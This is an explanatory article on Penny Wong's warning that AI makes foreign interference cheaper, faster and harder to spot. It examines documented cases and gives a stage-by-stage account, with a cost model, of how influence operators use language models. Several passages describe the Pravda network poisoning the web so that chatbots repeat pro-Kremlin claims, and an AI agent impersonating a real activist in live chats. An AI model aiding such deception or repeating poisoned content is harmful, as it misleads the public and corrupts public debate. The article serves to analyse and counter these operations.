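# Penny Wong's warning that AI makes foreign interference in Australia faster and cheaper

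## What did Penny Wong say, and what is foreign interference?

On 24 November 2026 Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, told the Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) is making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise". Her speech took the place of a foreign policy white paper, the official document in which earlier governments set out their view of the world. Foreign interference is activity by or for a foreign power that is coercive, corrupting, deceptive or clandestine and that goes against Australia's interests. It does not include foreign influence, which is a foreign government's open and lawful attempts to persuade, such as those embassies in Canberra make every day. Australian governments were worried about interference well before today's AI systems existed.

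### The speech

Wong's 35-minute speech, "Securing Australia's future in a changing world: Australian foreign policy for a new era", was organised around six shifts in world power, the fifth of which was technology. Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026), published the day before, listed others, including changes in how the United States and China define and pursue their interests, the influence of middle powers (states about as powerful as Australia), the growing threat or use of force and coercion, and the difficulty of getting countries to act together.

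Wong gave the interference warning in her passage on technology. She argued there that AI and other emerging technologies are spreading faster than any earlier revolutionary technology, and that nobody can fully foresee their effects on daily life, economies and armed forces. *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026), a report in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, quotes the warning as delivered. Wong told senators that technology is already changing how wars are fought, how information is manipulated and how foreign actors can interfere in Australian society. She said "the threat of foreign interference is becoming more sophisticated", then addressed how AI affects its speed, cost and recognition.

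Wong's office released excerpts in advance, as The News International's *Australia eyes AI as major foreign policy challenge to gobal democracy* (2026) noted, and several outlets based their 23 November coverage on those rather than the delivered speech. The two versions agree closely where both exist, with one difference in scope. Reuters, paraphrasing the excerpts, wrote of interference in Australia's democracy, while Information Age quoted the delivered speech as referring to interference "in our societies". The second phrase is broader because it covers acts such as a foreign government frightening a student out of attending a protest, even when no election is near.

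According to the advance text quoted by Reuters, the Australian government is making important technology, infrastructure and computer networks more resistant to attack. It will also pass a law requiring any company that builds frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to follow safety and security rules if it operates in Australia. Wong also promised to work with other countries so that the race to build such models does not reward "speed over prudence", a line that Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) reported from the chamber. She cited Australia's part in shaping international rules on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety as precedents.

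### Why a speech and not a white paper

The last foreign policy white paper appeared in 2017. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *防境外勢力干預民主 澳洲將AI列為國安重大挑戰* that Wong said she was not writing another because white papers go out of date too quickly, and a major speech lets a government respond sooner when politics or technology shifts.

The record supports Wong. Lowy Institute's *Penny Wong and the unlamented death of the foreign policy White Paper*, published in the Sydney think tank's magazine two days after the speech, is not neutral, as its title shows, but its history is hard to dispute. The first white paper, in 1997, ran to nearly 100 pages and was meant to look fifteen years ahead, but the Asian economic crisis that year undermined its assumptions about regional prosperity. The second, in 2003, was about twice as long and came out a month before the invasion of Iraq, which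 the Lowy commentator thinks it was largely written to justify. Labor's one attempt, "Australia in the Asian Century" in 2012, came from the prime minister's department and filled 320 pages even after cuts. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Launch of the 2017 Foreign Policy White Paper* described the 2017 edition as the first in over 14 years and the most comprehensive ever. That edition came out during the first Trump presidency, and the Lowy commentator doubts that any official has since consulted it for guidance.

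A speech is easier to update than a white paper, and giving it in parliament has democratic value. But the format makes particular claims harder to check. Wong had thirty-five minutes to cover six shifts, the American alliance and the government's own plans, so each shift got less than six minutes on average. A white paper could have given interference a chapter, with cases and perhaps some figures.

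### What Wong and others had said before

Foreign interference was already being discussed in 2017. *The 2017 foreign policy white paper*, an article The Strategist published at the white paper's launch that year, argued that foreign powers were able to interfere by exploiting political alienation, which was also feeding populism and protectionism.

The Australian Foreign Minister's later address, *Working for Australia in the world*, lists "political interference and disinformation" with unsustainable lending and coercive trade measures as pressures that states put on smaller neighbours. The address dates from after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The minister argued that all of these pressures erode a country's ability to make its own decisions. That argument is about sovereignty and doesn't depend on any particular technology.

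AI came into Wong's speeches separately from foreign interference. Earlier in 2026, she spoke in the Philippines on the sidelines of a meeting of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The advance text, as reported by Garbutt-Young in *Minister vows 'single power' won't set country's future*, described AI as "reshaping the foundations of our societies and the nature of conflict". The first half of that phrase appeared again in the Senate in November. The November title also has a precedent, since Wong's *Speech to the ANU National Security College* (2024) was titled "Securing Our Future". Much of the November speech was therefore established language. The November passage connected the two subjects by saying that AI is changing societies, foreign powers are interfering in them, and the first makes the second easier.

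### How people received it

Much of the commentary focused on topics other than Wong's AI warning. AAP's *Australia urged not to abandon US in changing order* (2026), the national news agency's preview, led with her case for staying in the American alliance despite the uncertainty Donald Trump has caused, and did not mention AI. Wong argued that leaving would give Australia "fewer choices" and make it more vulnerable, and that domestic politics could still change American foreign policy, as the midterm elections had just shown.

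The Lowy Institute's *Hug and hope is still Australia's alliance mantra*, published on 2 December, noted that the alliance is not among the four "pillars" Wong named for Australian policy (region, relationships, rules and resilience), although the part on relationships was mostly about the United States. It accused Wong of arguing against leaving the alliance, which it said hardly anyone proposes, when the serious critics want more autonomy within it. It also discussed AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and complained that no minister has explained how Australia keeps its sovereignty as the American military presence grows.

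The AI passage drew less comment. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only the technology part of the speech, quoting it at some length, and left out the warning about interference. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive, Prins Ralston, told Information Age, which the society publishes, that Wong "is right to treat AI as a security issue", but objected that a country cannot shape a technology it cannot operate. He cited a single Microsoft fault that had disrupted the federal police, the security service, the post and health services ten days earlier, and large Australian companies sending technology jobs offshore. His complaint about capacity is fair, but it does not address whether AI really makes interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise, a claim that went largely unexamined that week.

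### Three claims in one sentence

Wong's sentence contains three comparisons, and each could be true or false without the others.

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. The people running it have to pick a target, write the material, put it into natural Australian English or the language of a migrant community, set up accounts to carry it, and respond to events as they happen. "Faster" could refer to any of these tasks, but speed matters most for the last. A false story that appears within an hour of an event can spread unchallenged until someone checks it, whereas after three days it has to compete with accurate reports.

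If AI makes interference cheaper, governments that already interfere could do more of it, or governments and contractors that could not afford it before could start. These two outcomes call for different defences. It also matters which costs fall, because interference could accurately be called cheaper even if most of its costs stayed the same. Suppose writing and translation make up a fifth of an operation's budget (the figure is invented). If AI made both free, the operation would still cost four-fifths of what it did before.

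"Harder to recognise" is the least clear of the three, because there are at least two things to recognise: that the content is false or machine-made, and that a foreign government is behind it. A viewer may see at once that a video is fake but have no idea who made it. An investigator may trace a network of accounts to a particular government while thousands of readers still think the accounts belong to their neighbours. The difficulty also depends on who is looking. Voters, platforms and intelligence agencies have very different tools, and AI could make interference harder for one of them to recognise while helping another get better at detecting it.

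Wong's remarks, as reported by Information Age and Reuters, include no baseline for comparison, no estimate of the time or money AI saves, no count of operations and no figure for the share that used AI. She did cite recent foreign disinformation operations. These cases can establish that such operations happen, but showing that they are cheaper than they were five years ago would also require knowing what the older ones cost.

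Wong also did not claim in that sentence that interference would have any effect. An operation can be quick, cheap and well hidden and still change nobody's mind. "More sophisticated" may hint at greater success, but it describes the effort, and her three comparisons concern the people who run operations and the people who try to spot them, rather than the audience.

### What counts as foreign interference

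The definition asks who is acting and how. There has to be a foreign power, or someone working for one, and the conduct has to be of at least one of the four kinds named, as well as contrary to Australia's interests. Some invented cases make the kinds plainer:

- **Coercive:** an official warns a student in Sydney that her parents overseas will suffer if she speaks at a rally.
- **Corrupting:** a businessman passes a foreign government's money to a councillor in return for a vote.
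- **Deceptive:** a contractor abroad runs what looks like a local news site in Queensland and fills it with stories that suit the client.
- **Clandestine:** a member of a political party works to get a candidate selected on a foreign government's instructions, and keeps quiet about the instructions.

Of these cases, Wong's warning best fits the fake news site, since AI can write the stories. It hardly fits the bribe, which takes as much money as it did thirty years ago and still requires a private meeting. It partly fits the threat to the student, because software that translates and sorts social media posts could help a government find its critics abroad, but a person still has to make the threat. So even if all three of Wong's comparisons are right, they apply to only part of what the term covers.

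Four neighbouring activities are easy to confuse with interference.

*Foreign influence*, unlike interference, is lawful. An ambassador practises it when she publishes an article under her own name urging Australia to drop a tariff. Readers know who is speaking and can allow for her interests. If her embassy secretly paid an Australian academic to publish the same article as his own view, that would be interference. The difference is concealment, so "harder to recognise" describes a more central part of the problem than "faster" or "cheaper".

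*Espionage* is the secret taking of information, as when a defence official copies submarine plans for a foreign intelligence officer. Someone who engages in foreign interference is trying to change an outcome in Australia rather than obtain information.

A *cyberattack* is an intrusion into computer systems or an attempt to disrupt them, as when hackers working for a foreign state break into an electricity company's network. *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, called AI an "unprecedented" cyber threat in October 2026. The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an 80 per cent rise, and pointed to hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea. Those figures are about hacking and are not evidence of interference, although the two are easy to confuse when both involve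 AI and a foreign government.

*Disinformation* is false content spread by people who know it is false, such as a post giving voters the wrong polling date. A teenager in Perth can produce it without any foreign involvement. Foreign interference can also use true content. For example, a foreign intelligence service could leak genuine emails through an invented whistleblower, which may do more damage than a forgery.

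A single operation can fall into several of these categories. For example, hackers might break into a party's mail server (a cyberattack), read the emails (espionage), and then publish a selection under a false Australian name in the week before a vote (interference). AI may make the categories even harder to tell apart. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told a parliamentary committee in an October submission that easier access to AI tools is "likely" to blur the distinction between state-sponsored activity, crime and broader influence activities. Information Age reported the submission alongside Wong's speech.

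The Australian Federal Police (AFP) investigates foreign interference offences. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, gathers intelligence on interference and spying and advises the government. As 葉 reported, ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, recently warned that hostile foreign powers may secretly seek control of AI infrastructure in Australia, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that having such capability onshore makes it a target for people who want to interfere. They are concerned that foreign powers will target data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, whereas Wong was describing AI as a tool that foreign powers already have. A country could guard all its data centres and still not stop fake news sites run from overseas.

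Attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation and with how much certainty, is also difficult for both agencies. Because the definition requires a foreign power, nobody can properly call a fake video of a politician foreign interference without some reason to think a foreign power was involved. The maker might be a state, a scammer or a local prankster, and the video may look the same in each case. McCartney listed attribution among the challenges AI brings for police, and asked for stronger capabilities to identify those responsible.

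## Which operations against Australia lie behind the warning?

The published accounts of the speech do not name the operations Wong meant. Reuters mentioned only "recent foreign disinformation operations", and Information Age identified none.

On the day Wong spoke, the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, reported that an Iran-based operation had used AI to invent a journalist who wrote about Australia. This operation is likely one of those behind the warning, but the link is unconfirmed. Miller (2026), in *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists*, retold the ABC's findings for a website hostile to the Iranian government and added that Wong was expected to raise the case in parliament. Miller dated those remarks 25 November, a day after the Senate speech, so either the date is wrong or Wong planned to speak twice. Reuters wrote of operations in the plural,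 so there was presumably at least one more.

### The journalist who did not exist

The Iranian case is unusually well documented because the operators did much of their work in ChatGPT, where its maker, OpenAI, could see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers this network, which the company called "Bogus Bylines", and a Russian one aimed at other countries.

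According to Miller, the operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in more than a dozen online publications between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles criticised the war between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) noted that the network posted more after the war began.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German-language account, describes how the operators worked. They typed instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT check and rework the articles, then write covering letters to editors. They offered the articles to small and medium-sized outlets around the world under names such as "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison", and opened matching social media accounts. Most of these personas supposedly lived in the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches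 of comments in English and Persian.

The evidence that these people were in Iran is fairly strong. They used VPNs to disguise where they were connecting from, but OpenAI still found that someone had used the accounts from Iran. The name "Michael Harrison" had also turned up in March, when Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped an Iranian campaign. It is less clear who employed them. Miller blames "the regime", but none of the findings Miller relays points to a particular ministry, security service or contractor. Private enthusiasts could have left the same evidence, but that is less likely because the work of placing articles continued steadily for more than a year.

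The Australian part of the operation was small. The ABC traced at least two articles and several posts to a persona called Alice Johnson. In March 2026 the website Middle East Monitor published an article under that name, which presented Australia's lack of any immediate plan to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz as a sign that Washington and its allies were divided. About a month later Geopolitical Monitor, another international affairs site, published a second, which used Australia's cut in fuel taxes to argue that Western countries were having to absorb the cost of the war. Johnson's X account, now suspended, had more than 100 posts, including videos of Sydney protests against a visit by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and material showing Grace Tame, a former Australian of the Year, criticising Israel.

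Only two of the nearly 100 articles were about Australia, which suggests it was a side interest. Their argument that America's allies are wavering may have been meant for readers in Washington as much as in Canberra. The facts in the two articles also seem to have been true, since Australia had cut the tax and had no immediate plan to send ships, but the operators faked the author. This was deceptive, and it counts as foreign interference if a government was behind it, but it is only loosely "disinformation".

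Nobody has established how many Australians read the articles. Miller cites an estimate by Semrush, a web-traffic firm, of about 22,000 visits from Australia in October. That figure appears to cover the whole Middle East Monitor site, and October was seven months after the article came out. The site also posted the article to its two million or more Facebook followers, though not all of them necessarily read it. OpenAI judged that the campaign's social media posts drew little direct response, but that the placements in established outlets gave it a wider potential audience.

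In the opening sentence of a report reproduced in Cedar News' *Iran-based operation used ChatGPT to create fake news, influence Australians* (2026), the ABC credits AI with creating a fake journalist who then wrote news articles. The details from OpenAI indicate a smaller role, in which ChatGPT edited the articles and wrote the letters pitching them. The operators still had to decide what to argue, pick the outlets and get the articles past an editor. Their main gain was probably the fluent English of a plausible American freelancer, which a team working in Persian would otherwise have had to hire someone to provide.

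### Russia's websites and influencers

On 3 May 2025, the day of Australia's last federal election, the ABC published *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election* (Lavoipierre and Workman, 2025), about a website called Pravda Australia. It looks like a news site but belongs to the Pravda network, roughly 180 largely automated websites that repackage pro-Kremlin material. Viginum, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, had exposed the network in 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

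The analysts quoted by the ABC alleged that the network was trying to retrain chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on "the Russian perspective", and to widen divisions among Australians over the long term. Human visitors would hardly matter to such a plan, because chatbots are trained on web pages and many also search the web while answering a question. Someone who fills enough pages with the same claim could get a chatbot to repeat it by either route.

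*Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*, a November 2025 feature by Shvets and Scherer for the public broadcaster SBS, reports that researchers at CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted more than six million articles across the network. Five million of those were repurposed in several languages. Guillaume Kuster, CheckFirst's chief executive, said the sites publish nothing original, only reposts from Russian state media, Telegram channels and X accounts. The researchers also found nearly 2,000 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, which chatbots draw on for facts.

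Kuster was more careful than the ABC's analysts about motive. He said researchers could not conclude that anyone had built the network specifically to influence chatbots, only that its activity was having that result. CheckFirst and others, including NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims online, had confirmed that popular chatbots repeated Pravda content. Neither the ABC's analysts nor Kuster estimated how often Australian users saw such answers or believed them.

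Wong described AI as a tool that makes interference easier to carry out, and automation surely helps one organisation keep 180 websites supplied with content. The more novel element is that chatbots pass the sites' claims on to users. An Australian who would never open a site called Pravda might accept the same claim from an assistant that answers in a neutral tone.

ASIO, the domestic security service, has made a firmer accusation about a different Russian effort. In early November 2025 Burgess, its director-general, said at the Lowy Institute that the agency had connected some pro-Russian influencers in Australia to a media outlet based overseas. Russian intelligence "almost certainly" directs that outlet, he said. The influencers hid the connection and posted inflammatory commentary about anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches.

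The influencer case fits the definition of foreign interference better than anything else on the Russian side, because it involved a foreign intelligence service, a concealed relationship and an attempt to aggravate real disputes. The public has to take it largely on ASIO's word, as Shvets and Scherer's account of the speech gives neither the influencers' names nor the size of their audience. The case also does not depend on AI, since the influencers were people with social media accounts. Burgess worried in the same speech that AI could take radicalisation and disinformation "to entirely new levels", but that was a warning about what AI might do.

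### The 2025 election

Pravda Australia was active in the weeks before the May 2025 election, and none of the other cases came closer to an Australian vote. That timing does not show that it affected the result. The analysts described a long-term project, and a chatbot that picks up a claim in April may not repeat it until well after polling day.

Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney told SBS that the amount of misinformation during the 2025 campaign was a reason to reopen the debate about legislation. That misinformation includes whatever Australians made up or shared themselves, so her remark is weak evidence of foreign interference. In October 2026 the electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, warned that AI is making democracy harder to protect. AAP's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reported his view that AI is boosting misinformation and worsening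 threats against political figures, and that the remedy is not solely his responsibility. He was speaking about elections in general. The published accounts of Wong's speech, given eighteen months after the 2025 vote, contain no example from that campaign.

### Invented quarrels for advertising money

Penny Wong herself appeared in one of the fake stories eleven weeks before her warning. On 9 September 2026, a Facebook page called 365 Daily News claimed that Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, had confronted Wong at a Senate estimates hearing over A$82 million of government funding. Senators question ministers and officials about spending at these hearings, but none took place that month.

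*Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*, Elmas's investigation for AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of the national news agency, examines a Facebook page that began posting about Australian politics in August. Facebook's transparency details place the page's managers in Vietnam. The operators pick two public figures who might plausibly dislike each other, make up a clash between them and illustrate it with a composite picture. A comment under the post links to an ad-filled website where the story continues. On 26 September the page falsely claimed that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called the conservative television presenter Peta Credlin an "insult to Australian values". More than a dozen other foreign-run pages carried near-identical posts, some under names unrelated to politics, such as Gaming Video and Future Cinema. Indonesian users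 then copied the text to make money from the traffic.

A second Vietnamese-run page, Mood Space, worked in the same way. Elmas debunked three of its September posts in *Foreign-run page spreads political disinformation*. One described Credlin belittling the environment minister, Murray Watt, in a television debate that never took place. Another described the former Liberal leader Peter Dutton insulting Albanese while accepting an award. The third described the Liberal MP Andrew Hastie warning that Albanese faced 30 years in jail over the return of Australian citizens from Syria. This is the most believable of the three because the citizens did return and Hastie had criticised the government over it.

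The business extends beyond Vietnam. Elmas's *Foreign disinformation pages target Australian senator* found that pages run from Vietnam and the Philippines had invented an interview in which Senator Fatima Payman called the television host Natalie Barr a racist. Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* described a Sri Lankan page, Aussie News Today, that passed off AI-generated pictures as photographs of breaking news. Australian researchers had already uncovered a network of hundreds of Facebook pages carrying deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices that show real people doing or saying things they did not) of Australian politicians. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style* notes that the researchers linked the network to an influencer business in Sri Lanka, and that Facebook was paying out on about a tenth of the pages. Three days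 after Wong's speech, Driver's *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages* reported that foreign-run pages were posting AI-made pictures of the federal MP Helen Haines in a wheelchair, with invented quotes, after she had gone to hospital.

AI made some of the images. Elmas found that the Credlin and Watt picture contained an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. Elmas's checks do not establish whether AI also wrote the stories, though that would easily explain why the posts were so numerous and so alike. There are no figures for how many people saw them. Some readers believed them. One person who shared the A$82 million story added "More Labor corruption!"

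These operations are foreign and deceptive, but on present evidence they are not foreign interference, because nobody has shown that a government directs them, as the definition requires. The advertisements suggest an ordinary commercial motive. The evidence so far shows that the operations defraud readers and perhaps harm public debate.

The politics of the posts complicates that a little, because the quarrels from 365 Daily News and Mood Space nearly always show a Labor government figure being attacked or behaving badly. A foreign government that wanted to weaken Labor might order similar posts, but a page owner might also publish them after noticing that angry conservative readers click more. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because every link leads to a website full of advertisements. To change that judgement, an investigator would have to find something the pages do not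 need for profit, such as payment or instructions from a government body, or a run of posts that pushed a foreign policy position and earned nothing.

The Lowy Institute commentary says a state could rent or copy the same set-up and hide its propaganda among what it calls AI slop, the synthetic content made in bulk to attract attention for commercial ends. That is plausible, and cheap pages with an established Australian following would have some value to a foreign intelligence service. The commentary does not claim that this has happened with the pages aimed at Australia. Facebook's transparency details would be of little help in detecting it, because they show which country a page's managers are in but not who pays them.

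### Interference that needs no AI

The gravest acts that Australia has attributed to a foreign government in this period were arson attacks. On 26 August 2025 Albanese announced ASIO's assessment that Iran had directed at least two antisemitic attacks in Australia: the arson at Lewis' Continental Kitchen, a kosher business in Sydney, in October 2024, and the firebombing of the Adass Israel synagogue in Melbourne that December. Burgess said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used a chain of intermediaries to hide their involvement. Australia expelled the Iranian ambassador, the first ambassador it had expelled since the Second World War. Iran denied responsibility.

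The same state may be behind both of these attacks and the Alice Johnson articles. The articles exploited arguments about Israel and the war. The arson frightened Jewish Australians directly, and hiring local criminals through middlemen to carry it out did not require a language model. The arson is also more firmly attributed, because ASIO named a government and a military organisation, while OpenAI could identify only the country where the people behind the articles were based.

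The same holds for much of the pressure on migrant communities. In his February 2025 threat assessment, Burgess said that several foreign governments were monitoring and harassing people in Australia, threatening critics and their relatives, and pressing some to return to the countries they had left. Threats against relatives work because critics know that the government can reach their families. Burgess also described a plot to lure a human rights activist from Australia to a third country, where the plotters would stage an accident. In the November speech, he said that at least three countries were willing and able to carry out killings in Australia.

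ASIO head Mike Burgess forecast in February 2025 that AI would help foreign powers spread false stories and deepfakes and wear down trust in institutions. But that forecast was one item in a long account of spying, intimidation, sabotage and terrorism.

### China objects

Burgess delivered the latest annual threat assessment at ASIO's headquarters in Canberra in late June 2026. He did not mention China, but the Chinese ambassador, Xiao Qian, who was in the audience, objected to a video of news clips that ASIO had played beforehand. Your Democracy's *sub judice contempt interferences*, a blog post that reproduces a report by the ABC's Tom Lowrey, says that most of the video concerned antisemitism and the Bondi terror attack, but that it also covered the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of spying on a Buddhist association in Canberra.

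In an opinion piece sent to Nine Newspapers, Xiao accused ASIO of "casting aspersions" on China and asked what harm an official video might do to people whose cases were still before the courts. Earlier in June, ASIO and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners had issued a statement warning that Chinese intelligence services were using sites such as LinkedIn to find recruits. Xiao called the statement slanderous and said the agencies had no substantive evidence. He wrote that China had never interfered in Australia and had long suffered from interference at home.

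An ASIO spokeswoman replied that since the ambassador supported the rule of law, he should consider the convictions of a Melbourne man who had tried to interfere in Australian politics for the Chinese Communist Party and a Sydney man who had passed information to Chinese spies.

The two convictions are hard to square with Xiao's claim that China has never interfered, because a court tested the evidence in both. But they do not resolve his complaint about the video, which concerned people whom no court had yet convicted. Intelligence agencies can also rarely meet his demand for evidence in public, whether or not they are right.

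The cases the two sides argued over involved informants, recruiters and a community group. The most technical tool among them was LinkedIn, which was used to find people worth approaching. Neither side brought up a Chinese online campaign aimed at Australian voters, so the dispute offers some support for Wong's claim about interference but none for her claim about AI.

### How much of this is AI?

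In the documented cases, the operators mostly used AI for routine work: correcting English, writing polite letters to editors and making pictures. People chose the targets, and the deception often relied on weaknesses that predate AI, such as an editor not checking a freelancer's identity or a reader not looking up whether the Senate was sitting. The Pravda network is the exception, because chatbots themselves spread its message.

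The cases that used AI most were not the most serious. The busiest producers of AI-made images of Australian politicians appear to want advertising money. The acts that led Australia to expel an ambassador were arson attacks carried out through intermediaries. The Iranian byline operation falls between these. It clearly used AI and probably had state backing, but its Australian audience may have been very small.

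AI's real share is probably larger than these cases suggest, because each source reveals only some of the activity. OpenAI can see only its own customers, so it catches operators who choose ChatGPT. A better-prepared service could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use outside its maker's control, and leave no record with any company. Fact-checkers find posts that are public and false, so they would have missed the Alice Johnson articles, whose facts were mostly sound. ASIO publishes a fraction of what it knows. However, an operation that nobody has noticed may also have had very few readers.

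The cases support a modest version of Wong's warning, that people working from abroad, some of them probably for a government, already use AI to produce material on Australian subjects. No one investigating these operations has worked out how much time or money the same articles, pages or pictures would have taken to produce without AI.

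## How does AI make interference faster and cheaper?

AI saves the people who run influence operations much of the time they used to spend on writing, translation and paperwork. It helps them less with keeping fake accounts running or getting people to read their posts. The cost of a single post can therefore fall much further than the cost of a campaign.

The most detailed evidence concerns operations aimed at countries other than Australia. Much of it comes from AI companies, which choose which cases to publish and usually can't see what happens to the material after it leaves their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nine influence operations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and says it picked notable cases rather than typical ones.

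### The work, stage by stage

Someone planning an operation first has to choose an audience and learn what divides it. Anthropic found links between an Istanbul technology company and a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which was built with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. This work would ordinarily take a team of analysts. The builders still had to obtain the records and find a client, and their attempt to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator apparently failed.

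Governments can also use AI to single out individuals. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts and uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Such surveillance can support coercive interference.

AI most visibly reduces the work of writing. One person in a rural district of Bangladesh used a program connected to Claude to produce fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favouring the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the peak output of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posed as Americans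 online around the 2016 US election, at almost 1,000 items a week from a team of 400. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the Russian team also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, which reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Anthropic found no sign that the Bangladeshi stories spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

Much of what AI writes for these operations never reaches the public. Three Iranian state-aligned bodies used Claude to draft campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise need a fully staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who supplied propaganda to a local radio station used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used Claude to score articles by the station's staff and recommend which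 of them to dismiss.

Translation used to limit how many countries a small team could reach. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. Quality still depends on the tool and on how well the text is checked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages. The operators used ChatGPT to write English posts promoting the site, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian, but they did not use it to write the site's own articles. A German speaker would have caught the mistake at once, but apparently none checked the text.

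Images and voices can reach audiences that text does not. The Bangladeshi operator turned the stories into audio and video for livestreams because the intended viewers were rural people with limited literacy. The French agency's network gave many of its fake commenters AI-made profile photos. Forgery can still depend on access to original material. The operator in the Central African Republic forged military and police documents from original design files, which someone first had to obtain.

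Running false accounts remains expensive because operators still have to acquire accounts, make them look established and replace the ones that social media platforms remove. Software can handle the repetitive parts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in China who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. The Malaysian platform controlled about a thousand accounts on X. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a campaign by Chinese law enforcement against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. According to the operators, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

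Holding many conversations at once used to be very hard, because each reply depends on what the other person has just written. Anthropic found people aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement using a shared AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) to impersonate real people. They copied one activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. A mistake could expose the deception to someone who knows the activist well, so the AI's replies may still need careful supervision. Cambodian romance scammers, who faced a similar problem, let a chatbot play a flirtatious receptionist and then brought in human operators as the conversations went on, according to OpenAI.

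Operators have to report the results of an operation to their superiors, and AI is good at this too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that a Russian team working in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked likes and views, including those its own fake accounts had produced, and one user asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Finding out whether any Malaysian voters had changed their minds would have required paying for a survey.

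### A simple cost model

The difference between a cheaper post and a cheaper campaign is easy to put into numbers:

*total cost = fixed costs + number of posts × cost per usable post*

*cost per usable post = (generation + review time × wage) ÷ share usable*

Fixed costs, such as accounts, software and managers, stay the same however much the operators post. Generation is the price of one draft from a model. Dividing by the share usable accounts for the drafts that a reviewer reads and rejects.

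The figures in this example are illustrative. A writer paid A$30 an hour who spends 10 minutes on each post costs the operation A$5 a post. A model produces a draft for A$0.001, and a reviewer on the same wage checks it in one minute, which costs A$0.50. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs A$0.501 ÷ 0.75, or about A$0.67. The operation needs 10,000 posts and has fixed costs of A$20,000.

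| Who writes the posts | Cost per post | 10,000 posts | Whole campaign | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A$5.00 | A$50,000 | A$70,000 | – |
| Model, one-minute review | A$0.67 | A$6,700 | A$26,700 | 2.6 times cheaper |
| Model, five-minute review | A$3.33 | A$33,300 | A$53,300 | 1.3 times cheaper |
| Model, no review | A$0.001 | A$10 | A$20,010 | 3.5 times cheaper |

With a one-minute review, writing becomes over seven times cheaper, but the whole campaign becomes only 2.6 times cheaper. The last row assumes that the operators post everything, including the quarter of drafts a reviewer would have rejected. Its total is close to the minimum, because the operators would still spend A$20,000 on everything else even if writing were free. Savings on writing alone therefore could not make this campaign more than 3.5 times cheaper.

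The time saved on writing is easier to turn into an advantage. Writing 10,000 posts at 10 minutes each would take one person about 44 weeks of 38 hours. Reviewing the roughly 13,300 AI drafts needed to get 10,000 usable posts would take just under six weeks. A network can also respond to one event in many places at once. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region.

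Slow steps elsewhere in an operation can offset that advantage. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and it refused. By the end of the month, the user had returned and asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. About two weeks from plan to launch is quick for a bureaucracy but far too slow to respond to a breaking event.

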